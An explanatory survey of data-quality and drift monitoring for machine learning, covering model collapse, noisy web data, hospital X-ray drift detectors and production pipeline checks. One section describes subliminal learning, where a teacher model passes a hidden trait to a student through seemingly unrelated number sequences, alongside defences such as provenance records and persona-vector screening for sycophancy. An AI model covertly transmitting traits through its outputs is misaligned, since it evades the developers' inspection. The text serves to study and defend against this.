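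Several standard quality checks would have missed the junk or rated it above the control posts. The popular junk had a slightly more varied vocabulary than its control posts. Exact duplicates made up 5.1% of the junk and 14.1% of the control posts, so a filter for repeated text would have removed a larger share of the harmless posts.

The popular junk scored higher on toxicity than its control posts by 0.14 standard deviations, which a z-test could detect with about 800 posts in each group. But the junk sorted by content differed more from its control group (0.26 standard deviations) and did less harm. Negative sentiment was higher in the popular junk and lower in the junk sorted by content. An operator could easily have found that the posts differed, but not which difference mattered.

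A rolling baseline wouldn't help either. If a team updates its model every month with random posts from X and the platform hasn't changed, each month's posts look like the previous month's. Yet training on random posts lowered Llama 3's score on long texts by more than 17 points. The team would have to compare the posts with the model's original training text. Comparing average length would be enough to show a large difference.

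Popularity is harder to check because the text doesn't contain it. Selecting posts by popularity alone widened the gap on science questions to 16.6 points, compared with 10 for length alone. Popularity was only weakly correlated with length and quality, so a pipeline that discards the like counts loses information that the rest of the data doesn't replace.

Training a copy of the model on a sample of the new data and testing it is more informative than any of these checks. After one pass through the 1.22 million tokens, the junk-trained model scored 72.3 on long texts, while the control model scored 91.7. A developer who does a trial run like this can find damage of that size before release. However, the tests must cover the skill that suffers, and someone has to choose them in advance.

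### Random gibberish

Crawled web text also contains gibberish, for example when a crawler decodes a page with the wrong character set. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues measured its effect by training small GPT-2 models from scratch. They added random tokens to a clean web collection of eight billion tokens, so that random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the mixture.

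The usual measure of training progress is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. Adding 5% noise to the training data raised the loss on clean text by about 0.2%, and adding 20% raised it by about 1%.

The explanation is that a model can usually tell from the preceding tokens whether it is in a real sentence or in gibberish. It can then treat the two separately. With a share α of noise, the training loss is

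(1 − α) × (loss on clean text) + α × (loss on noise).

Let p_c be the typical probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that fitting the noise lowers p_c by a small amount ε and raises p_n by ε/k. The training loss then changes by about

(1 − α)ε/p_c − αε/(k p_n).

Fitting the noise lowers the loss only if α is greater than k p_n/(p_c + k p_n). Random tokens contain almost nothing to learn, so k is large. For example, if p_c is 5.5% (a loss of 2.9), p_n is 1 in 50,000 and k is 150, noise below about 5% of the data doesn't change the best model.

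This argument assumes that clean text and noise never follow the same tokens. Long runs of random tokens nearly meet this condition. A wrong text encoding often garbles a few letters in an otherwise readable page, and neither the argument nor the experiments cover that case.

Ru and colleagues also warn that performance on later tasks can get worse even when the loss looks fine, but their evidence is weak. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal features for four text classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and between 71.1% and 71.3% with random noise.

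Accuracy fell only with noise whose token numbers clustered in the middle of the vocabulary list. The model trained on it had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained with 5% random noise, but its average accuracy was also lower, at 69.8%, so choosing by loss would have meant choosing the worse model for these tasks. When Ru and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, accuracy was about the same with clustered noise (71.1%) as without noise (71.0%). They trained only one model for each kind and amount of noise, and the smallest task had 376 test examples, so chance may account for part of the 1.4-point drop.

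An operator can easily detect pure gibberish because any working language model assigns it very low probabilities. The same check misses machine-written text, which tends to consist of tokens to which a language model assigns high probabilities.

### Training on a model's own output

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the one before it. According to the summary of their result in *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed, an effect usually called model collapse.

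Repeatedly fitting a Gaussian to its own samples illustrates the mechanism. The first fit estimates the mean and variance of 100 real values from a bell-shaped distribution. Each later fit uses only 100 new values drawn from the previous fitted curve.

Each fit has a small chance error, and the next generation treats the fitted curve as the truth. The variance also tends to shrink, even if every estimate is right on average, because its errors multiply. A rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original. With n values per generation, the typical variance after t generations is about

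σₜ² ≈ σ₀² × exp(−t/(n − 1)).

With 100 values per generation, the standard deviation typically falls to 60% of the original after 100 generations and to 8% after 500. In the original distribution, about one draw in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. When the standard deviation has fallen to 60% of the original, fewer than one draw in a million is that far out, if the mean hasn't moved.

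A rolling baseline misses this drift too. Each generation's values are centred on the previous sample's average, so a z-test comparing the two samples at the 5% level raises an alarm in only about 0.6% of generations. Comparing the new values with the original 100 shows the loss of spread clearly, if someone has kept the originals.

Real training sets are so large that this effect would barely change their overall spread, but rare content is more vulnerable. Suppose something appears in 3 of a million documents and each model reproduces its training data faithfully, apart from chance. The probability that it is missing from the next million documents is about 5%. Once missing, it can't return, and the probability that it has disappeared rises to about 60% after ten generations.

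### Keeping the original data

The calculation assumes that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers usually add new data to what they already have. In their experiments, performance got worse with each generation when synthetic data replaced the old data, but not when the data accumulated.

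The Gaussian example shows why. Suppose the variance σ² is known and only the mean has to be estimated. With replacement, every generation adds another independent error, so the squared error grows as σ²/n, 2σ²/n, 3σ²/n and so on. With accumulation, the second batch is half of the pool, the third is a third of it, and each new error counts for less. The expected squared error is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …),

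which never exceeds 1.64 σ²/n. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a limit with the same factor, π²/6, for linear regression.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers use the term for several different things, and that some of the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, a model trained on the accumulating pool does collapse, because its squared error after 100 batches is 1.64 σ²/n, compared with 0.01 σ²/n for 100 batches of real data. It doesn't collapse by the more common definition, which requires the model to get steadily worse.

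Work from 2026 mostly studies mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly retrained a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, on artificial ten-dimensional data, with fresh real data in every round. The distribution stayed stable with 90% real data but gradually spread out with 10%. A monitor that checks only for lost variety would have missed this change.

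*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that even 1% real data changes the picture. In the Gaussian example, the squared error with a share r of fresh real data levels off at

(σ²/n) / (1 − (1 − r)²).

With 1% real data, the error is 50 times that of a single fit. With 10% it is 5.3 times, and with 90% it is 1.01 times. Even 1% therefore keeps the error from growing without limit, but the remaining error may still be large if n is small. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) stresses the need for a high enough proportion of real data. It also calls recovery from collapse nearly impossible, though a developer who has archived the original data can presumably train a new model.

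Another theoretical result, from *Context Collapse*, is that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The remaining error may be small, though. In the Gaussian example, if 0.1% of the data come from a distribution whose mean is off by one standard deviation, the estimated mean will always be off by 0.001 standard deviations, no matter how much data is added. For many purposes, that error is too small to matter.

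Filtering synthetic data can also cause harm. Developers often keep the generated examples that most resemble trusted real ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) points out that if an organisation has only a narrow sample of real data, this selection removes the diversity that its sample lacks. For example, a filter that drops every value more than two standard deviations from the current mean removes only 4.6% of the data in a bell-shaped distribution but reduces the variance by 23%. If this happens in every generation, the standard deviation falls to about half after five generations, however large the dataset is. A data validation rule that treats unusual records as errors would have the same effect.

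These studies isolate one mechanism and repeat it, often with small or artificial datasets. A company usually trains its next model on old web pages, licensed text and machine-written text from several models, and may not know how much of each it has. The experiments show why the company should keep a dated copy of its older data, but their results can't be used to predict how much a particular mixture will reduce performance.

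### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The methods so far look for text that is strange, repetitive or too uniform. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that appear unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model is instructed to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". Its output never mentions cats. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal or answers with cat puns.

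Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. A linear approximation shows why. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ in the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A small training step towards those outputs (using squared error and a learning rate η) changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

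Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher in this approximation, whatever the inputs are. If the student starts from another model, its J is different and the step has no particular reason to point towards the trait.

The finding is relevant to unintended noise because developers often train new models on the output of their older ones. If the older model has an unnoticed quirk, neither a keyword filter nor a human reader will find it in a list of numbers that model generated. A record of which model produced each file is a better safeguard, because the developer can use it to check whether the old and new models share an origin.

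Training on numbers from the cat-loving teacher has a different average effect from training on numbers from an ordinary copy, so the two sets of numbers must have different distributions. In principle, a two-sample test with enough data from both could detect the difference. The test couldn't identify the trait, and the developer would need output from a copy known to be free of it.

It is not clear how common the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in a small Qwen model, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, full training runs may be less prone to the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside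 researchers can test this explanation only on open models.

### Predicting the effect before training

Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that inspection can work better if it uses the model's internal signals. They choose a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, and prompt the model to answer questions with and without it. They then average the model's internal activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. They call the resulting direction in the model's activation space a persona vector.

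To screen a training example with prompt x and answer y, they compare y with the answer y′ that the model would have given by itself. If a(x, y) is the average activation over an answer and v is the persona vector scaled to length one, the example's score is

[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v.

A high score means that the example is more sycophantic than the model's usual answer, as measured from the model's internals. The average score over a dataset predicted how far fine-tuning would shift the trait, and the individual scores identified the examples most likely to cause the shift.

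Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training changes a model only where the data differ from what it already does. A set of answers that averages 2 on this scale should leave a model that already scores 2 roughly unchanged, but should push a model that scores 0 towards sycophancy. A filter that uses only the text would rate the dataset the same in both cases.

The method has been tested on question-and-answer data for fine-tuning, where it is practical to generate the model's own answer for every example. Doing that for trillions of tokens of web text would take far more compute. The developer also needs access to the model's activations and must decide which traits to look for, so a screen for sycophancy would not detect an unexpected fondness for cats.

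## Observation of image models in hospitals

Hospitals keep X-rays for years, along with the date, the machine's settings and a radiologist's report. Researchers can run a classifier on these X-rays in their original order to see when a detector would have raised an alarm and whether the classifier's accuracy had changed by then. The reports provide the labels, and the changes in the images are real rather than simulated. Two teams did this with chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

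### Three hospital sites in the first wave

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They fine-tuned an existing classifier on 10,000 scans from early 2016 to recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. A program extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

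The researchers compared three detectors that need no labels. One reduces each X-ray to 512 numbers with an autoencoder, another uses the classifier's 14 output probabilities, and the third combines both sets. All three then apply an MMD test. To look for the pandemic's effect, the researchers compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with a baseline of 500 from an earlier one, leaving 30 days in between. Both periods moved forward through the archive.

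The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The second alarm makes sense because the baseline was rolling and the reference images by then came from the pandemic, so a return towards normal looked like a shift. Kore and colleagues show the pandemic result only for the combined detector, so it is unclear whether the images or the classifier's outputs revealed the change.

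Samples of 500 images were enough to detect a pandemic but not smaller changes. When the researchers added extra men to a random sample of patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with 500 images per group. With 4,000 per group, the combined detector raised an alarm once the extra men made up 40% of the new sample. If half the patients are normally men, the share of men would then be 70%. A large provider would need days to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, and a small one would need months. A hospital that counted the sex recorded with each X-ray would have 80% power to detect the same rise with about 90 patients per group.

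Some groups were much easier to detect than others. The combined detector noticed 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35, but only 30% extra patients over 65. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a group makes up a share s of the normal population, adding a fraction e of extra patients from it moves the average of any image feature by

e(1 − s) × (the group's average − everyone else's average).

Young adults made up 6% of patients and people over 65 made up 62%, so the factor e(1 − s) is 4.7% for young adults and 11.4% for the older group. The gap in sensitivity is therefore smaller than it looks. Rarity doesn't fully explain the differences in detection, because extra inpatients (57% of the population) were easier to detect than extra outpatients (19%). Detection presumably also depends on how different a group's X-rays look.

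### An average that does not move

The classifier's accuracy barely changed when the pandemic began. Kore and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by the AUC, averaged over the findings. For each finding, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it.

A steady average is weak evidence that the classifier coped well with the new images and that the detector's alarm was false. If the AUC for one of 14 findings drops by 0.10, the average drops by only 0.007. In another test, the researchers added patients from one hospital site, and the average scores changed by less than 3%, while some scores for individual findings changed more. Monitoring each finding separately would reveal these changes, but the individual scores are noisier.

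The labels also limit what the average can measure. The 14 categories were fixed before the pandemic and did not include COVID-19, so a model can keep its score on them while classifying a new disease as normal.

The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a hospital flags every X-ray that scores above 0.5, and new image processing raises all scores by the same small amount. The order and the AUC stay the same, but the hospital now flags more healthy people. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a related problem with Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service. A trial at 12 sites, in which the system had no influence on care, revealed a distribution shift that required a new threshold.

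Even a regular check against labels can miss a decline in accuracy if the checked sample no longer matches the patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels cases from 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once its mix of patients. If the model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, the sample's error rate is 9.2%. If the mix of patients reverses and the hospital keeps its old sampling plan, the sample's error rate is still 9.2%, but the true rate is 18.8%. An alarm about the inputs would not measure accuracy, but it would help by prompting someone to redraw the sample.

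### A score built from three kinds of data

The second team used a monitor based on *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022). The original version combined image metadata, image appearance and model outputs into one score of how closely new X-rays resemble the reference data. Soin and colleagues tested it by replaying a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital and simulating a broken filter, which let side views through to a model trained on front views. The model's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and to about 0.75 once only side views remained. The similarity score also fell, to about −4 and then −8. When they added three pediatric X-rays for every original one, however, the score dropped much further than the accuracy did.

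Those faults were artificial. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) tested a successor called MMC+ on 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, dated July 2019 to June 2021. They trained a classifier for nine findings on the first three months of data and used the next three months as reference data. A language model extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports.

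Every day, MMC+ compares the last 30 days with the reference data. It measures one distance for image appearance (1,024 numbers per image from a pretrained medical network), one for the classifier's nine outputs, and one for each of 17 metadata attributes, such as the scanner model and the patient's age. The score is

MMC+ = Σ α(ψ − ζ)/η.

Here ψ is a distance, and ζ and η are the mean and standard deviation of that distance for 30-day windows within the reference period. The weights α add to one, with a third each for appearance, outputs and metadata. A high score means the new data are unusual. The monitor uses labels only to set the metadata weights, which depend on how closely each attribute's distance followed the AUC during the reference period.

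The reference data contain no examples of a shift, so the researchers derived the alarm threshold from Cantelli's inequality. It states that a quantity with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 reaches a value T with a probability of at most 1/(1 + T²), whatever the shape of its distribution. For a false alarm probability p per window, this gives

T = √((1 − p)/p).

With p at 1%, T is 9.95, which they rounded to 10. For a bell-shaped distribution, 2.3 would have been enough, so the threshold is conservative. But the inequality requires the true mean and standard deviation, and three months contain only about three 30-day windows that don't overlap, none of them in spring or summer.

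Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March 2020. The study's counts of missed windows imply that the score first reached 10 on 6 April, when 28 of the window's 30 days fell during the pandemic. It then stayed above 10 until the end of the series. The 234 windows before the declaration produced no false alarms, but this is limited evidence. Judging by their dates, only 69 of these windows end after the reference period, and they overlap so much that they amount to little more than two separate months.

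Merkow and colleagues also ran the MMD test that Kore and colleagues had used, and its p-value repeatedly crossed the alarm threshold when nothing substantial had changed. The sample size formula predicts this. The hospital performed about 3,700 chest exams every 30 days, and with that many records per group, a z-test has 80% power to detect a difference of only 0.065 standard deviations. The distance between the distributions can stay small even when the p-value is tiny, so it is a better measure for a busy hospital.

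The table shows how often the AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | Windows in normal range, score below 10 | Windows in normal range, score 10 or above | Change in AUC during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Rose |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% | Rose slightly |
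| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% | Rose slightly |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 85% | 81% | Moved both ways |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% | Varied widely from the start |

Accuracy was therefore less predictable when the score was high, and the classifier got better at detecting several findings. Someone who used it only to find lung opacities would have had no reason to switch it off. The left-hand column shows that accuracy could also be abnormal when the score was low. For enlarged hearts, the AUC was outside its normal range in 29% of the windows without an alarm. These windows include the 27 days that the monitor missed at the start of the pandemic, which may explain much of that figure.

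A change in beam direction likely caused the problem with enlarged hearts. Around June 2020, the share of X-rays with the beam entering from the front rose from under 20% to over 40%. In these X-rays, the heart is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. The files record the beam's direction, so plotting it could have revealed the change.

Beam direction had not followed the AUC during the reference period, so the combined score gave it a weight of only 0.0008, the smallest of all. A rise from 20% to 40% puts its distance about 35 standard deviations above normal but adds only 0.03 to the score. The appearance and output components can still react to such a change, but this helped little here because the alarm had been on since April and could not signal a new change in June.

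Merkow and colleagues suggest auditing the model after a lasting shift and then choosing new reference data. When they used data from October to December 2020 as the new reference, the score returned to its normal range. The classifier was still worse at recognising enlarged hearts, so without the audit, the new reference data would only have stopped the warnings. Microsoft employs four of the study's nine authors and has applied for a patent on related methods.

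### A change that cannot do harm

It is hard to prove that a change detected in an archive was harmless, because some other measure might have shown damage. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a change that is harmless by design. They distinguish changes that a test can detect from those that affect the model's outputs (task-relevant) and those that worsen a chosen performance measure (harmful).

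The study used ChestMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays, and two existing classifiers. Each classifier turns an X-ray into a list h of 1,024 features, and its last layer computes the scores for five findings as z = Wh + b. Because there are 1,024 features and only five scores, the features can change in many ways without changing any score. For instance, if a score were 2h₁ − h₂, raising h₁ by 1 and h₂ by 2 would leave it the same. In general, any change δ to the features with Wδ = 0 has no effect on the scores.

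Badea and colleagues made six such changes, using a stricter version that preserved all 18 of each classifier's outputs. A detector that compared the principal components of the features (PCA) raised an alarm every time, while one that compared the five scores never did. Both were correct, because the changes altered the features without affecting the outputs.

The researchers also altered the X-rays themselves in ten ways, including blur, darker edges and lower resolution, each at three strengths. They did not test JPEG compression. With 200 images per group, the feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the score detector in 52%. At the median, 86% to 87% of the change in the features, measured by squared size, lay in directions that do not affect the five scores.

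Whether a change did harm depended on the measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct answer (0 or 1), so it penalises probabilities that are too high or too low even if they rank the cases correctly. The AUC depends only on the ranking. Badea and colleagues tried to predict the loss on each measure from a single signal, testing their formula on a kind of damage and a classifier that were not used to fit it. The table gives the prediction error divided by the error from guessing the average harm from the other kinds of damage, so values below 1 are better than guessing.

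| Signal | Loss in Brier score | Loss in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 |
| Change in average scores | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| MMD on main feature components | 1.11 | 0.57 |

The signal that performed best for the Brier score performed worst for AUC. Part of its success with the Brier score was to be expected, because the signal and the score are calculated from the same probabilities. The planned statistical comparison covered only the Brier results, so the AUC results are exploratory and need follow-up. A third measure, calibration error, improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and damage.

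A further experiment with two other networks produced the opposite failure. The researchers shifted all the scores for a finding by the same amount, which leaves the AUC unchanged but can make the probabilities less accurate. The score detector flagged all four of the larger shifts, each of which worsened the Brier score. The feature detector missed all four, so a hospital that relied on it and the AUC would not have found the problem.

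The study is a laboratory test on public images, and its 30 conditions don't imitate any particular hospital's faults. The two main classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set, but the researchers kept them and disclosed this. The low AUCs weaken the predictions of harm, but not the proof that a correct alarm can be irrelevant to the model's answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing detectors also raise such alarms on real hospital patients' records.

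### What an archive leaves out

Each hospital series contains one large event, the same one in both. MMC+ flagged hundreds of windows after April 2020, but they count as a single successful detection and can't show how often the monitor would catch an ordinary fault.

The pandemic also changed the patients. At Massachusetts General, the share of images from inpatients rose from 14% in the reference period to 28% afterwards, and the share from portable machines rose from 28% to 51%. In Canada, people with other illnesses stayed away from hospitals. Sicker patients are more likely to need an X-ray in bed, so researchers can't use the archive to separate the effect of the images from the effect of the illnesses. A software update, by contrast, changes the images without changing the patients.

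*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covered 498 machines, which is most of those in the UK's breast screening programme. Image-processing versions and settings differed between machines, and software versions changed over time. The audit examined metadata and did not measure the effect on any AI model. A dated list of software updates would give researchers many small events to test detectors on, rather than a single large one such as a pandemic.

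An archive also can't show what staff would have done with an alert. Nobody treated patients on the basis of these classifiers' answers, and radiologists in March 2020 didn't need a monitor to notice that their X-rays had changed. An alert about beam direction in June might have been more useful, because staff could have ignored the classifier's answers on enlarged hearts for the affected images or had it retrained. But after two months of continuous alarm, they could also have dismissed the alert. Kore and colleagues call for hospitals to have guidance on what to do after a detection, and Soin and colleagues noted in 2022 that US approval rules could discourage changes to a model already in use.

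Little experience from live use has been published so far. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, based on user feedback, audits and reports of harm. The Mayo Clinic has released 17 algorithms into its radiology practice. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) at the clinic found few reports of practical experience to learn from.

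One example from outside imaging is a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel uses to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), a monitor detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test in mid-2023, while the model was in service. Researchers then reran the model on data from the following 15 months, with and without a correction for the shifted values. They concluded that the shift could have affected the final risk scores if the model had relied more heavily on that test.

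## Observation of production data pipelines

Large web companies check live data every day, whereas the hospital researchers replayed archived data. The companies check this often because they train their models on the previous day's user activity, so a fault can enter a new model within hours. Most of the published evidence on how well these checks work comes from the people who built them.

### Checking data against a schema

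Breck and colleagues at Google described an influential system in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). Its core is a schema that sets rules for each feature, such as its data type, whether it may be missing, and which values it may take. The system drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers correct it. When new data break a rule, an engineer fixes either the data or the rule.

One example shows how a small bug can corrupt a model's training data. An engineer rewrites the code that prepares inputs for the live model. One feature comes from another server, and when the request to that server fails, the new code writes −1. The model still makes predictions for the affected users, but they are less accurate. The pipeline logs these inputs and later uses them as training data. Since −1 is a valid integer, the training code accepts it and the next model learns from it. This continues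 until someone finds the bug.

A schema with a lower limit of zero would catch this bug. But if the system drafted the schema from data that already contained −1, the permitted range may include −1, and only an engineer who knows the feature would recognize the value as an error.

Google's system also compares training data with live data. Where it can match a live record to its copy in the training set, it compares the two values directly. Otherwise it compares distributions, using the largest change in the share of any single value:

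d = maxᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of value i in the training data and qᵢ its share in the live data. If the bug writes −1 into 3% of live records and the training data contain none, d is 0.03. Like the hospital monitor MMC+, the system uses a distance and not a p-value, so someone has to choose a limit. A limit of 0.01 catches this bug and a limit of 0.05 doesn't. The comparison also stops working once the faulty records have entered the training set.

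### A recommender that learns from its own logs

*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), the conference version of *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, describes pipelines at Meta that had many data faults despite already having schema checks. The models in these pipelines recommend media by predicting whether a user will click on an item. The pipeline logs every prediction with the features used to make it, and a job retrains each model on the latest logs every few hours or days. One day's data take up several petabytes and contain tens of thousands of features.

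Before a new model replaces the old one, the job tests it on a small part of the logs that it did not train on. This test can miss a data fault because the test records contain the same fault. Suppose a bug sets the length of every soundtrack to zero. The new model learns to do without that feature and may still pass the test. When engineers fix the bug, the model starts to receive real lengths, which it has not learned to use.

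The schema checks fell short mainly because people had to maintain them. Engineers had to list the features and write limits for each one, while the data kept changing and colleagues kept leaving. Many were responsible for features someone else had created and didn't know the normal range. Engineers eventually abandoned an earlier tool at the company that required them to set alert thresholds by hand.

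With 20,000 tests, checking every feature against its past distribution produces many false alarms even when nothing has changed. Weekends also differ from weekdays, so a test that compares Saturday with Friday raises an alarm every week.

### How GATE compares one day with earlier days

Shankar and colleagues built a method called GATE to reduce these false alarms. It never goes back to the raw data of earlier days, which would be too large to search and which privacy rules may put out of reach. Instead, it reduces each day to a summary with six statistics per feature:

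- the share of records in which the feature has a value
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the approximate number of different values
- the share of the most common value
- the Wasserstein-1 distance from the previous day, which measures how far values would have to move, on average, to turn one day's distribution into the other's

GATE then expresses each statistic as a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its average over the previous seven days. If 98% of records normally have a value for a feature, with a daily standard deviation of half a percentage point, a day when only 93% do gets a z-score of −10.

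Next, GATE groups features whose daily statistics tend to move together. Engineers often create several features from one fact, such as whether a user watched a video for at least one, two or five seconds. If people watch slightly less on one day, all these features change, and a method that counted them separately would treat one ordinary fluctuation as several anomalies. GATE averages the size of the z-scores within each group, so the group counts once.

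Each day is now a list x of 6v numbers, where v is the number of groups. To judge day t, GATE finds the earlier days that resemble it most and averages the distances to them:

score(t) = average of ‖xₜ − xᵢ‖ over the nearest share f of earlier good days.

With 20 earlier days and f at 25%, GATE uses the five most similar days. A Sunday can therefore match other Sundays, even if it differs from the Friday before. GATE leaves days that engineers already know to be bad out of the comparison. If the score is unusually high compared with recent scores, GATE raises an alarm and can list the groups and features that deviate most.

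Grouping features can hide a fault that affects only one of them, and Shankar and colleagues note that an engineering bug typically breaks a single feature. If one feature in a group of 20 has a z-score of 15 and the others have 1, the group's average is only 1.7. The method is better suited to faults that affect many related features.

The seven-day average is also a rolling baseline, so GATE's z-scores return to normal once a fault has lasted a week.

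### What two months of data can show

The evaluation used two recommender pipelines with at least 20,000 features each, one from 5 June to 5 July 2022 and the other from 15 July to 15 August. The researchers counted a day as bad if the model's loss rose too far above its seven-day average, if its probabilities were too far from the actual outcomes (calibration error), or if clicks fell too far below their seven-day average. They did not look for faults in the data to classify the days. They repeated the analysis at three levels of severity. The numbers of days in the table follow from the published failure rates.

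| Level | Rise in loss | Calibration error | Fall in clicks | Bad days, first pipeline | Bad days, second pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 10 of 30 | about 19 of 32 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 7 | about 15 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 5 | about 14 |

The main measure was precision at 90% recall, or the share of alarms that are correct when the threshold is low enough to catch nine in ten bad days. GATE performed best throughout, although a simpler method using only Wasserstein-1 distances matched it at level 3 in the first pipeline and at level 2 in the second. GATE's precision was on average 2.9 times that of the baseline in the first pipeline and 1.3 times in the second. The baseline was an existing method that also looks for similar earlier days but doesn't group features.

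With five bad days, a method reaches 90% recall only if it catches all five, because four would be 80%. Its precision at that recall therefore depends on the bad day that is hardest to recognise. Suppose a method ranks four bad days highest and the fifth comes tenth of 30. Its precision is 5 out of 10, or 50%. If the fifth came 20th, precision would be 25%. A single day can double or halve the figure, so 2.9 could easily have been 1.5 or 4 in another month.

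The ratio for the second pipeline looks small partly because bad days were common. Raising an alarm every day would have given a precision of 44% at level 3, so no method could have beaten the baseline by more than a factor of about 2.3. GATE's average precision, which covers all thresholds, was about 10% below the baseline's on this pipeline. Shankar and colleagues consider the first pipeline more typical because most of their pipelines fail less often than the second.

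The definition of a bad day is a bigger problem. Clicks can fall because of a holiday or a slow week, even if every record is correct. An alarm on such a day counts as a success, though blocking the new model might be the wrong response. A data fault that lasts longer than a week stops counting as a rise in loss or a fall in clicks, because both are measured against a seven-day average. Missing a lasting fault would therefore barely lower GATE's score in this evaluation.

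Finally, the researchers set the thresholds in hindsight, whereas an operator has to choose one before knowing which days will be bad. GATE also had too few earlier days in its first week to give meaningful alerts.

GATE helped engineers diagnose one real incident, though only after a model's performance had dropped sharply. After several days, nobody had found the cause. The model had more than 10,000 features, most of which had at least one unusual statistic. Many of the features in the group that GATE ranked as most unusual concerned audio, which led engineers to a bug in the app's sound. Shankar and colleagues write that engineers used GATE mainly to anticipate drops in performance and that it reduced false alarms for on-call staff, but they don't report how many faults it caught before a drop.

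### Eleven days without an error

A company without a schema check can still prevent a long failure by adding one. *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran* (Arun, 2026) describes an incident at the advertising company InMarket, where Arun was a data engineer. The company's pipeline combined records of ads, clicks and locations to count the people in each target audience. An advertising network that supplied some of the records renamed a field without warning. The pipeline used that field to match records between tables, so the matches failed.

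Most data software does not treat a failed match as an error. If fewer records share a key, the program writes a shorter table. One pipeline ran for 11 days with every job marked as successful and audience counts 40% wrong before a client noticed that its campaign was doing badly.

In another incident, a supplier's feed stopped, but the pipeline still created a folder each day. The monitoring software checked only that the folder existed. The next program processed the empty folder successfully, and three days of audience data were missing by the time a client saw zeros on its dashboard.

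Arun now checks incoming records against a schema before any other step. This should catch the renamed field on the first record, because an expected field is missing and an unknown one is present. He also counts files and bytes to detect the empty folders. Neither check would detect a problem if the supplier kept the field's name but changed its meaning, for example from seconds to milliseconds.

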